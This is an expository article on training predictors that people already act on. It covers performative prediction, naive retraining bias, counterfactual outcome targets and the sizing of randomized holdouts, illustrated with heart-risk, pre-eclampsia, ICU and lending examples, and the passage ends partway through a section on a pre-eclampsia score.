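# Randomized holdouts and counterfactual outcome targets for training deployed predictors

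## What goes wrong when a predictor learns from outcomes it influenced?

Randomized holdouts and counterfactual outcome targets are methods for training a predictor that people already act on. A predictor here is any statistical or machine-learning model that uses facts about a case to estimate what will happen, such as whether a patient will have a heart attack or a borrower will default. Organisations periodically refit these models on newer records, which partly reflect the old model's influence because doctors and lenders have been acting on its output. The two main remedies are to withhold predictions from some cases at random and to estimate from logs of past decisions what would have happened otherwise.

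A performative prediction changes the outcome it is about, through the actions people take on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would move the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast can still exist. If forecast and outcome both lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, the function's graph must somewhere meet the line on which the two are equal. A forecaster who publishes the value at that point will be right. Perdomo and colleagues supplied the general theory for machine learning in 2020, by letting the distribution of the data depend on which model is in use.

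A forecast can come true in this way and still be a poor guide to action.

### Two outcomes, only one of them seen

The notation comes from the statistics of cause and effect, and *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) applies it to risk scores. X is the features of a case, meaning the facts known when someone has to decide. T is the decision, 1 if someone acts and 0 if nobody does. Y is the outcome, with 1 for the bad result. Each case also has two potential outcomes, Y⁰ (what would happen without the action) and Y¹ (what would happen with it).

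Their own application is a child welfare hotline. X holds the details of the call and the history of the people involved, T records whether the call worker opens an investigation, and Y records whether the hotline receives another referral within six months. The worker either investigates or does not, so the record can show only one potential outcome:

Y = T·Y¹ + (1 − T)·Y⁰

If she investigates and no second call comes, nobody can find out whether one would have come if she had left the family alone. More data about that family would not help, because the outcome without an investigation never happened.

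A model fitted in the ordinary way estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for cases with features X under whatever mixture of decisions people happened to make. A worker deciding whether to step in needs something else, namely the risk if she does not, E[Y⁰ | X]. The size of the gap is easy to work out in a simple case. Let π(X) be the propensity, the probability that a case with features X receives the action, and suppose that among cases with the same features nothing else that bears on the outcome affects who receives it. Then

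E[Y | X] = E[Y⁰ | X] − π(X) × (E[Y⁰ | X] − E[Y¹ | X])

The ordinary estimate is lower than the untreated risk by the share of cases treated times the amount of risk that treatment removes. The error is therefore largest for cases that people often treat and that respond well, which is also where Coston and colleagues locate it. If nobody acts on the prediction, or the action has no effect, the gap is zero and ordinary refitting does no harm.

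### A worked example of naive retraining

Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk of an adverse event if untreated and a 10% risk if treated, figures taken from *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023). Suppose also that the chance of treatment equals the score, so a patient who scores 0.50 has a 50% chance of getting the drug.

The first model, fitted before anyone used a score, correctly predicts a risk of 0.50 without treatment. Doctors then treat half the group, which lowers those patients' risk to 0.10, so the observed risk for the whole group is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30. Naive retraining refits the model on these outcomes as if the earlier score had not influenced them. The new model therefore predicts 0.30, doctors treat fewer patients, and the observed risk goes back up.

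| Round | Score in use | Share treated | Observed risk, which becomes the next score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 38% | 0.348 |
| 4 | 0.348 | 34.8% | 0.361 |
| Limit | 0.357 | 35.7% | 0.357 |

Each new score equals 0.50 − 0.40 × the previous one. The scores alternate above and below 0.50 ÷ 1.40, or about 0.357, and each is 40% as far from that value as the one before. They converge to this value, where the score equals the risk it produces, even though the untreated risk is 0.50 throughout.

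At the resting point the model passes the usual test of accuracy, since it predicts 35.7% and 35.7% of the patients have the event. They are nevertheless worse off than under the first model. Out of every hundred, about 36 now have the event, against 30 when the score was 0.50 and doctors treated half of them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues object to stable scores on just this ground: the score prompts a milder intervention than the untreated risk would justify. (They put the resting point at 30% by way of illustration, which would require doctors to respond more strongly to a given score.)

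Lenert and colleagues described predictive models in 2019 as "victims of their own success". In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed what happens when such models are refitted repeatedly. In their model, each round draws a fresh sample from the same population, a higher score always prompts a larger intervention, and the fitting is perfect. Even so, successive scores oscillate. If people respond mildly, the oscillation dies down around a single value, as it does above. If a small rise in the score near that value lowers the observed risk by at least as much, the scores tend towards a permanent swing between two values.

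A strict cut-off is an extreme case. Suppose doctors treat everyone who scores 0.40 or more and nobody else. If a group scores 0.50, they treat the whole group, and its observed risk falls to 0.10. The refitted score is then 0.10, so they treat nobody, the risk returns to 0.50, and the cycle repeats. No score matches the outcome it produces, because the response jumps at the cut-off. Simon's argument applies only when the response is continuous.

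The error also affects how the model weighs particular features. Liley and colleagues imagine a score that correctly treats a certain drug as a cause of emergency admissions. Doctors see the scores and take patients off the drug, fewer of those patients end up in hospital, and a model refitted on their original prescriptions and later admissions underestimates the drug's danger. Similarly, high estimates of influenza risk can lead to widespread vaccination, which makes the risk appear low, and a naive reader of the new figures would conclude that vaccination is no longer necessary. Better statistical methods do not solve this problem. Liley and colleagues prove by counterexample that a model's measured performance can get worse from one round to the next even as the fitting method improves, which might persuade an organisation to keep an inferior score.

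### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

The prediction in the worked example is self-defeating because a high score brings help, and the help makes the prediction look wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospital readmission models, where a warning triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. In the paper's contrasting example, a model's forecast of death can lead a clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

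*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a self-fulfilling forecast that retraining reinforces. A hospital offers ECMO, a form of life support that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted survival is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so he does not get ECMO and dies. The same happens to similar patients, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%. ECMO technology may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital will not find out because none of them receives it.

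Routine accuracy checks mislead in opposite directions for these two models. When clinicians respond to a sepsis alarm with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the model appears to have overestimated the danger, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that staff may lose trust in a tool that is working. With the ECMO model, every death among the patients it excluded appears to confirm its forecast. The hospital lacks a different potential outcome in each case: Y⁰, the outcome without early treatment, for patients the sepsis model flagged, and Y¹, the outcome with life support, for patients the ECMO model excluded. A forecast of 0% may be a fair estimate of the excluded patients' survival without ECMO, but it does not show whether ECMO would save them.

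Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated intensive-care models to see what happens once a model influences doctors' decisions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* They held sensitivity at 90%, so the mortality model still caught nine in ten of the patients who would die. After one retraining, it lost 9 to 39 percent specificity (its ability to leave survivors unflagged), according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*. A mortality model created after the hospital had started using a separate kidney-injury model lost 8 to 15 percent, so a predictor can also get worse by learning from outcomes that a different predictor influenced.

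### Altered outcomes and selective labels

In medicine and child welfare, every case has a recorded outcome, but the action has altered some of those outcomes, so a single column mixes Y⁰ for some cases with Y¹ for others. A bank, by contrast, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so it has no repayment outcome for the applicants it refused. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that received one of the possible decisions. Coston and colleagues make the same distinction between their hotline data and loan approvals.

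Altered outcomes bias estimates of untreated risk even when the records are complete and carefully kept. With selective labels, every recorded outcome may be the right kind, since the lender wants to know what happens when it lends. But if the lender retrains on those records alone, it has direct evidence only about the kinds of applicants its earlier model approved. It can't tell from these records which applicants the model wrongly refused.

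Predictions can also alter outcomes in lending. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a poor score, and the higher payments help cause the default that the score predicted. The bank's data may therefore contain repayment records distorted by the interest rate, and no repayment records for the applicants it turned away.

### The QRISK3 heart-risk score

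QRISK3 uses English general practice records to estimate a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) introduced it as an update to QRISK2, a score used across England's health service. QRISK2's developers recalibrated it every year to the latest version of the patient database. Under national guidelines, a ten-year risk of 10% or more counts as high, and doctors may then prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol.

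Suppose a cardiovascular risk model is refitted every year, and a man scores 14%. His doctor prescribes a statin, which prevents the heart attack he would have had in the eighth year. The database then records his age, blood pressure and cholesterol with the outcome "no cardiovascular disease". With enough men like him, the refitted model predicts less risk from those features, and a later patient with the same readings may score under 10% and not get the drug. The model understates risk more when the drug is more effective and when doctors follow the score more closely.

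Hippisley-Cox and colleagues excluded people who were already taking statins when they developed QRISK3, but 696,387 of the 7,889,803 patients in the development data (8.8%) began taking them during follow-up. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) point out that the algorithm ignores these later prescriptions. Its estimate of risk is valid under the prescribing habits of the time, and in places with the same habits. A doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk and may treat too few people. Testing the score on other practices, as its developers did with 328, is unlikely to expose the problem, because doctors there were prescribing statins too.

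Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) estimated the size of this understatement in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, using risk models they built from the records of about 1.7 million patients in England. One version ignored statins started during follow-up, and the other allowed for them by assuming the 25% reduction in risk found in clinical trials. For men aged 65, the average predicted risk was 17.3% with statins ignored and 18.5% with the allowance. For women aged 65, the figures were 9.91% and 10.4%, on either side of the treatment threshold. Few individuals crossed the threshold, however, so the correction made little difference to who would get treatment. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* reports a similar exercise on nearly three million patients, 5.72% of whom started statins. The conventional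 model underpredicted risk among patients who never started statins, but a model that adjusted for treatment did not.

The bias in heart-risk scores is therefore real but modest, which fits the formula above. Statins remove about a quarter of the risk and only a minority of patients start taking them, whereas the treatment in the worked example removed four-fifths of the risk and reached half the group. The comparisons also cover a single fitting of each model, not a long series of refits. They don't isolate the score's influence either, because doctors would have prescribed some of those statins without QRISK.

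## Which counterfactual outcome should the predictor aim at?

The phrase "what would have happened if nobody had acted on the score" is ambiguous because doctors would prescribe some statins even without QRISK. It can mean the outcome if the patient had gone untreated, or the outcome if his doctor had never seen the score and had decided as usual. The choice affects which number the predictor should give and which experiment could supply it.

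### Three counterfactual targets

One target is the outcome without the action, E[Y⁰ | X]. Coston and colleagues call inaction the baseline decision, meaning the one under which it makes sense to assess risk. Clinical practice tends to assume this target. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that offering treatment to people with high scores implicitly assumes that the score is their risk without treatment.

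The outcome without the score is what would happen if people decided as usual but never saw the prediction. Some cases would still receive the action. Let π₀(X) be the propensity under usual practice, and suppose again that among cases with the same features nothing else that bears on the outcome affects who receives the action. Then

E[outcome without the score | X] = (1 − π₀(X)) × E[Y⁰ | X] + π₀(X) × E[Y¹ | X]

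Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose this target. One of their examples is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, which helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Women in the holdout would have no score, but their doctors would still treat them according to best practice without one. (An AI oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer has a target of the same kind.)

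A lender instead needs to predict Y¹, the outcome if it granted the loan, for every applicant. The outcome without a loan is not useful to the lender, because an applicant who gets no loan cannot default.

The targets differ for the patients whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. If clinicians without a score treat 25% of them, the outcome without the score is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.40. The outcome without the action is still 0.50, and naive retraining still settles at about 0.357. The table shows what happens if clinicians use each number as their score and, as before, treat patients with a probability equal to the score.

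| Score in use | What the number estimates | Share treated | Patients who have the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 25% | 40% |
| 0.357 | Outcome when clinicians use this very score | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.40 | Outcome without the score | 40% | 34% |
| 0.50 | Outcome without the action | 50% | 30% |

Any of the three scores is better than no score, and the untreated risk is the best of them. The treatment rule is artificial. Clinicians who knew both figures and had a cheap, safe drug would treat everyone, and only 10% of patients would have the event.

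Each number has a different use. A clinician deciding whether to treat a patient needs both the untreated risk, 50%, and the treated risk, 10%. If she mistakes the 40% for the untreated risk, she will think the drug removes 30 percentage points of risk when it removes 40. The 40% suits a hospital considering an addition to usual care, such as a follow-up nurse. It is also the baseline for judging whether the score is worth having. A planner can use the 35.7% to estimate how many events to expect if everyone keeps using the stable score.

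A holdout that withholds only scores directly measures only the 40%. In it, 75 of every 100 patients go untreated, and half of those 75 will have the event if clinicians chose the other 25 for reasons that are in the record or unrelated to the outcome. If clinicians instead treated patients who showed unrecorded signs of danger, the untreated 75 will be healthier than the whole group. To observe the 50% directly, the hospital would have to withhold the drug at random, which burdens patients far more. A lender has a similar problem. Hiding the score from its loan officers won't show whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, so it must grant some loans that it would otherwise have refused.

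Entering "no treatment" into an ordinary model does not produce the untreated risk either. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give the example of PREDICT, a five-year heart-risk model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. It predicts an 11% risk for one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication. Changing only the medication entry lowers the predicted risk to 8%. People who take the medication have probably had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out. The drug itself is unlikely to be harming her.

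The outcome without the score also depends on how local clinicians usually treat patients. If clinicians working without a score began to treat half of the patients, the outcome rate would fall from 40% to 30%, even with the same patients and the same drug. Untreated risk carries over more easily to new places and periods, as van Geloven and colleagues argued in 2020.

They also show that "untreated" needs its own definition when treatment can start later. For people waiting for a liver transplant, we can estimate how many will die before receiving one, or how many would die if transplants did not exist. The first number helps to manage a waiting list. The second is higher because it includes deaths that transplants prevent, and analysts who drop patients from the data at transplant have overestimated actual deaths on the list. They think only the risk without any treatment can inform the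 decision to start treatment.

### Accuracy for the world the predictor creates

The main rival to all these targets is performative stability. A stable predictor is accurate for the world that it helps to create. Let θ be a model, D(θ) the data that arise when people use it, and ℓ(z; θ) its loss, or penalty for error, on a data point z. The model is performatively stable if, for every alternative model θ′,

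E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ) in both cases

No other model would have fitted those data better, so refitting produces the same model. In the worked example, the stable score is 0.357. This aim is attractive in practice because the organisation does not have to withhold anything or estimate what it cannot observe, and the model passes ordinary accuracy checks.

Earlier theory guaranteed that retraining would reach a stable model only if people responded smoothly and weakly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, explains what it converges to more generally. He divides the average outcome into a stable signal s(X), which does not depend on the model, and a part proportional to the current prediction:

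E[Y | X] = s(X) + β × current prediction

In the worked example, s is 0.50 and β is −0.40, so retraining converges to s ÷ (1 − β) = 0.50 ÷ 1.40, or about 0.36. Plain retraining can diverge when β is large and positive, as when a video platform promotes whatever it expects people to watch, but a penalty on large predictions restores convergence. If β is the same for every case, retraining preserves the ranking of cases by their stable signal but not their absolute levels.

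Hardt also proves that two successive refits are enough to recover both parts. The scores went from 0.50 to 0.30 to 0.38, which are changes of −0.20 and +0.08, and the ratio of the second change to the first gives β = −0.40. The stable signal is then 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.50, which is the untreated risk. This would let a hospital calculate the untreated risk from its own retraining history without a holdout, but only if the response is linear and stays the same from one round to the next. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates β if conditions drift. Strictly, the stable signal is the risk at a score of zero. It equals the untreated risk here only because nobody treats a patient who scores zero, and the two would differ if clinicians treated some patients regardless of their score.

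When clinicians use a strict cut-off, there may be no stable score at all. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get round this by allowing an organisation to pick at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the whole mixture produces. They prove that any "no-regret" learning method generates one, however people respond to predictions. (A method has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.)

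In the earlier cut-off example, doctors treated everyone who scored 0.40 or more. An almost stable mixture would give a random quarter of the patients a score of 0.40 and the rest 0.39. Only that quarter would get the drug, so the observed risk would be 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.40, and changing the scores could hardly improve the fit. Identical patients would receive different care at random, and 40% of them would have the event, compared with 10% if doctors treated them all.

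Such a procedure must put each new model into real use, which is slow and expensive. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number of deployments needed. Its procedure uses the data from each deployed model to rule out a large part of the remaining range of models, then repeats. For a model with d parameters and a permitted error of ε, it needs roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments if the loss is convex, as squared error is. Tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles that number, whereas the no-regret route under squared error would need about a hundred times as many deployments as before. When ε is smaller than 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case. The reduction helps a platform that can release a few dozen models a year, but it is little help with a ten-year heart-risk score, where each deployment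 takes a decade to show its full results.

### How a stable score can hide need

Suppose a second group of patients has a 40% risk with or without the drug, so their stable score is 0.40. The original group's stable score is 0.357, because the drug works on them. Both scores are accurate, but ranking patients by them treats the second group as more urgent. Someone using this ranking to find the patients in most danger without treatment, or those the drug helps, would pick the wrong group. Hardt's result about ranking does not prevent this, because β differs between the groups.

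Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, draw a similar lesson from a well-known pneumonia model. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors used the score to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would lose that care and die more often than predicted. Suppose the forecaster's only goal were accuracy. A low score would be wrong because asthmatics would be sent home and do badly, and a high score would be wrong because they would get intensive care and do well. The only accurate score would be a middling one that leads to middling care, which would leave these patients worse off than before the model existed.

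Stability does not guarantee a small error. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Juan Carlos Perdomo proves that predictions can be almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted, and still do worse than other available predictions would. He notes that a stable model can have the greatest loss of any model when each model is judged on the data it brings about.

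Some users nevertheless want to know what will actually happen. Zezulka and Genin accept that such forecasts suit gamblers and insurers. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues would keep ordinary prediction models for planning care and for offering patients psychological support. A hospital manager ordering beds needs to know how many patients will fall ill given the treatment they are going to get. The 50% is the wrong number for her, and a stable forecast is better than one that goes out of date as soon as people act on it. The same forecast becomes a problem when a clinician uses it to choose the treatment.

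### Checking a counterfactual prediction against what happened

One objection to counterfactual targets is that they make a predictor look wrong, as the successful sepsis alarm did. Patients who score 0.50 have an observed risk of 30% because the alarm leads to treatment. Coston and colleagues warn that a valid model of untreated risk will fail a check against observed outcomes wherever treatment works.

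*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about a simple case in which a hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now uses a score with a cut-off to decide who gets treatment. A model that was calibrated on the old records will stay calibrated after deployment only if, for each kind of patient, either the treatment has not changed or it has no effect. A model that remains perfectly calibrated has therefore not changed anyone's outcome.

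A gap between predicted and observed risk does not show that a score is useful, because a score that overestimates everyone's risk and that doctors ignore also leaves a gap. The prediction therefore needs a test that matches its target. An organisation can check a prediction of what would happen without the score directly against a holdout. Checking a prediction of untreated risk requires untreated cases and an adjustment for how they differ from the rest.

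Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial that randomly assigns which caregivers can see the model. In the worked example, 30% of patients would have the event if their clinicians saw the score of 0.50, compared with 40% if they did not. That comparison shows whether using the score helps patients, which matters more than the score's calibration. It does not establish that the untreated risk is 50%.

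### Risk and benefit

The other objection is that untreated risk does not measure how much a patient would benefit from treatment, and it is harder to answer. A third group of patients might have a risk of 60% without the drug and 55% with it. They would have the highest untreated risk, but treating a hundred of them would prevent five events, compared with forty in the original group.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that makes this kind of mistake. To spare dying patients needless radiotherapy, the centre treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They now die even sooner, and the model separates short from long survival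 better than before. A perfect estimate of survival without radiotherapy would not have prevented this, because it would also have ranked these patients last.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the decision. Coston and colleagues distinguish between finding the riskiest cases and finding the most responsive ones. Child welfare agencies must respond whenever they have significant suspicion that a child is in danger, so they look for the riskiest cases. An employment office with a hundred training places has more choice. Zezulka and Genin imagine "doves", who would give the places to the people with the worst prospects, and "hawks", who would give them to those who stand to gain most.

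An earlier study by the same pair found the two aims compatible in Swiss data. Training helped high-risk workers more, although those workers had been less likely to get into the best programmes. Giving them priority narrowed the gap between men and women in finding work and did not raise long-term unemployment overall. The two aims may be less compatible elsewhere. Zezulka and Genin cite Sharma and Wilder, who found in data from randomised trials that the effect of treatment often does not rise steadily with predicted risk.

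This objection is valid against using Y⁰ alone. Estimating Y¹ as well resolves it, because the person deciding can then see both the need and the likely gain. Estimating both outcomes requires data on similar cases under each decision, and records of untreated cases cover only one.

### The dispute over what accuracy means

These disagreements stem from a philosophical question about what a prediction should be accurate about when it affects the outcome. Zezulka and Genin start from the sentence "This patient is high risk." It could mean that the patient is at high risk whatever the doctor does, or at high risk unless the doctor intervenes. An ordinary model estimates the risk if everyone proceeds as usual, which supports neither reading, so listeners supply their own. A caseworker who hears that a jobseeker is at high risk of long-term unemployment may treat him as urgent or hopeless, depending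 on her own outlook.

One school keeps the everyday meaning of accuracy and asks for a public prediction that comes true, which leads to performative stability. Another gives up some accuracy for better results. Perdomo argued in 2023 that predictors might not only forecast outcomes but also "actively steer them towards socially desirable targets". Zezulka and Genin object that steering treats the people who use the scores as instruments. They imagine modellers who skew the risk scores of unemployed women in Graz so that caseworkers will send more of them to training. The plan fails because the caseworkers eventually notice and discount the scores. Steering also requires agreement on the goal, which may be what hawks and doves are arguing about.

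Their own proposal still judges predictions by accuracy but changes what is predicted. A forecast estimates the actual outcome Y, while a "projection" estimates the pair Y⁰ and Y¹. A hawk and a dove can both use an accurate projection, because it shows what training would do for a given worker and leaves open who deserves training.

The proposal assumes, as Zezulka and Genin acknowledge, that announcing a projection may change the decision but does not change the potential outcomes. This could fail if staff grow careless with a patient who is predicted to do well in hospital, or if a patient overhears a grim estimate and responds less well to treatment. They think such effects are usually small when the people who decide do not deliver the treatment and either keep the figures to themselves or communicate them with care. Lending is harder if the score also sets the interest rate, because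 the outcome if the loan were granted then depends on the rate, and the lender has to specify which rate is meant.

Critics also doubt that projections are feasible. Grote and Buchholz argue that forecasts are often good enough and much easier to make. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because the umbrella will not affect the weather. In reply, Zezulka and Genin agree that such problems exist and leave open how often people mistake a treatment decision for one of them. Their argument is stronger for treatment decisions, but projections are harder to check than forecasts. Ordinary records eventually show whether a forecast was bad, but nobody can observe the outcomes both with and without treatment in the same case.

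## How large must a randomized holdout be, and who pays for it?

An organisation can find out what happens without a score by withholding it from some patients. Liley and colleagues mentioned this remedy briefly when they analysed repeated refitting, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues later worked it out in detail. Their main example is ASPRE, a pre-eclampsia score that uses ultrasound scans from early pregnancy.

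### The procedure

Suppose a health service refits such a score every five years. Near the end of each period, it randomly picks some pregnant women to form the holdout. Nobody calculates a score for them. Their doctors follow the best practice available without a score, prescribing aspirin where it seems right, and the service records who develops pre-eclampsia. The other women get scores from the existing model. The service then fits a new model to the holdout alone, leaving out the far larger number of women whose treatment the old score may have influenced. The new model scores everyone in the next five years except the women in the next holdout.

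If doctors chose which women could do without a score, they would probably choose those who looked healthy, and the new model would underestimate the risk for everyone else. Random selection prevents this. The service holds women out late in the period so that the new model can learn from the most recent data available. Recent data matter because the main reason for refitting a score is drift, a gradual change in the patients or in how their features relate to the outcome.

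The outcome also has to appear before the model is refit. Pre-eclampsia appears within months, but patients in the holdout for a ten-year heart-risk score would have to go without a score for ten years. The new model would then reflect medical practice from a decade earlier.

### Why scored but untreated patients cannot serve instead

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reject the less burdensome option of continuing to score everyone and training the new model on patients who happened not to get the drug, because usual care includes some treatment. In the group from the earlier example, data from those patients can at best be used to estimate the untreated risk of 50%, not the 40% risk under usual care that a holdout measures.

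Without a randomized holdout, patient records may not be enough to estimate untreated risk. Suppose half of a group of patients look unwell in a way the records don't capture and have an untreated risk of 70%, while the other half have an untreated risk of 30%. If doctors treat only the patients who look unwell, a model trained on the untreated ones will predict a risk of 30% for the whole group, when the true average is 50%. If doctors instead treat everyone with a risk score above a cut-off, the model has no untreated patients with high scores to learn from.

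Adding treatment records to the model does not solve the problem either. Doctors decide whom to treat partly by the score in use, so treatment patterns change when the score does, and some of the doctors' reasons are not recorded. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do accept one kind of ready-made holdout, the patients of doctors who choose not to use the score. It works only if those patients are similar to other doctors' patients and those doctors treat people as other doctors would without a score.

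Some of the same researchers updated SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland, for which nobody had planned a holdout. Instead, they refitted the model naively and gave each patient the higher of the old and new scores. This guards against underestimating risk but tends to overestimate it, which can divert care from patients who need it more. They thought it satisfactory for a single update, but repeating it would make the overestimates worse, because a score that was once too high would never come down.

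### The trade-off in size

A larger holdout produces a better model, but more patients go without a score. Suppose N patients pass through the system in each period and n of them are in the holdout. Count costs as adverse events beyond those that would happen with a perfect score. Each patient without a score costs k on average. Each patient with a score costs c/n, because a model trained on more cases makes smaller errors. The constant c combines how much data the model needs with how much harm its errors do. The total is

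total cost = kn + (N − n) × c/n

Adding one more patient to the holdout costs k and saves about cN/n² through a better score. The two are equal, and the total is lowest, when

n = √(cN/k)

With N = 100,000, k = 0.02 and c = 5, the best holdout is √25,000,000 = 5,000 patients.

| Patients in the holdout | Extra events in the holdout | Extra events among scored patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 1,995 | 2,000 |
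| 1,000 | 20 | 495 | 515 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 195 | 245 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 45 | 245 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| 100,000 (nobody has a score) | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

A model trained on only 250 patients is no better than having no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the best holdout is always larger than this break-even size, and they advise planners who are unsure to err on the large side. In the example, a holdout 4,000 patients too small leads to a loss of 515, compared with about 231 for one 4,000 too large.

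At the best holdout size, the 5% of patients in the holdout suffer about half of the extra events, because each has an added risk of 2 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for a patient with a score. The formula also assumes that the next period has as many patients as this one, because withholding scores harms current patients in order to improve the score for later ones.

Holdouts suit large populations. If the population grows from 100,000 patients to 400,000, the best holdout doubles from 5,000 to 10,000, so its share falls from 5% to 2.5%. A hospital with only 1,000 patients would have to hold out 500 of them and would have 15 extra events in total, compared with 20 if it used no score.

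Error may not fall in proportion to 1/n. It can level off, and with some complex models it even rises for a while as data are added. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore offer two ways to estimate the best holdout size. One fits a simple curve to the harm at several training sizes, and the other uses a more flexible statistical model that needs more computation but can fit irregular curves. Both require an estimate of how much harm a weaker score would do. Researchers could measure this directly by giving some patients scores from models trained on less data, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call expensive and ethically doubtful. Otherwise, they could ask experts to estimate it.

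### How total cost grows with the population

A holdout is worthwhile only if it beats the alternatives over many rounds of updating. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare it with keeping the original score, with naive refitting, and with any other method whose average error stays above zero however much data it uses. They prove that each alternative's total cost grows at least in proportion to N.

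Keeping the original score harms patients because drift makes it less accurate for everyone. The proof for naive refitting covers two consecutive periods. If the score is accurate in the first period, doctors use it well, outcomes change a great deal, and the refitted score is badly wrong in the second. If the score is inaccurate in the first period, patients suffer then. Either way, the total harm over the two periods is proportional to the number of patients.

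With a holdout, total cost can grow more slowly, as N^(2/3). Suppose N patients arrive each year and the service updates its score every δ years. Leaving out smaller terms, the yearly cost is roughly

kn/δ + cN/n + dNδ

The first term measures the harm from withholding scores, the second the harm from training on limited data, and the third the harm from drift between updates, where d is the rate at which drift does harm. If the holdout grows as N^(1/3) and the time between updates shrinks as N^(-1/3), all three terms grow as N^(2/3). With a thousand times as many patients, each holdout is ten times as large, updates come ten times as often, and the total harm is a hundred times as high, so the harm per patient falls by 90%.

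This result depends on updating more and more often. If a service keeps to a five-year timetable, drift adds some cost for every patient, so even with a holdout its total cost grows in proportion to N. The best holdout size then grows as √N, as in the simple formula. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine an ideal service on the same timetable that can observe outcomes without the score while withholding the score from no one. As the population grows, the cost with a holdout approaches that of the ideal service, while the costs of the alternatives remain higher by some multiple.

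### What fails if the assumptions do

The proofs assume that risks drift gradually and unpredictably. If risks don't drift, the original score stays accurate and a holdout harms patients for no gain, though naive refitting would still do damage in that case. If risks change suddenly, as they might after a disaster, any score will be wrong until the next update, but a new holdout would at least make it possible to fit a new one.

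They also assume that a model's squared error shrinks towards zero as the holdout grows. The total cost with a holdout then grows as N^(2/3) if harm rises with the square of the error, and as N^0.8 if harm rises in proportion to the error. A model of the wrong form will keep some error however many patients it learns from, which makes the total cost grow in proportion to N. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues still expect that cost to stay closer to the ideal than the alternatives.

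A more questionable assumption is that the best possible score equals the outcome without the score. This is reasonable if clinicians give their usual care and use the score to decide who needs additional care. It is false in the earlier example, where using the untreated risk as the score prevented more events. The proofs therefore show that a holdout is an efficient way to learn the outcome without the score, but using that outcome as the score may not help patients most.

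The result about "any other method" is also weaker than it sounds. A method with a lasting error predictably incurs a loss for every patient, so the important claim is that no method without a holdout can remove that error. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues support this claim by showing that the outcomes seen while a score is in use are compatible with many different risks without it, so more data of the same kind cannot settle which is right. But they assume that nobody recorded the treatments. They accept that such records might help, but doubt that they could capture how much a score influenced a complicated medical decision.

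### The pre-eclampsia score

For their pre-eclampsia example, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, so N is 400,000 over five years. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women who seem at highest risk, whether or not they have a score to guide them.

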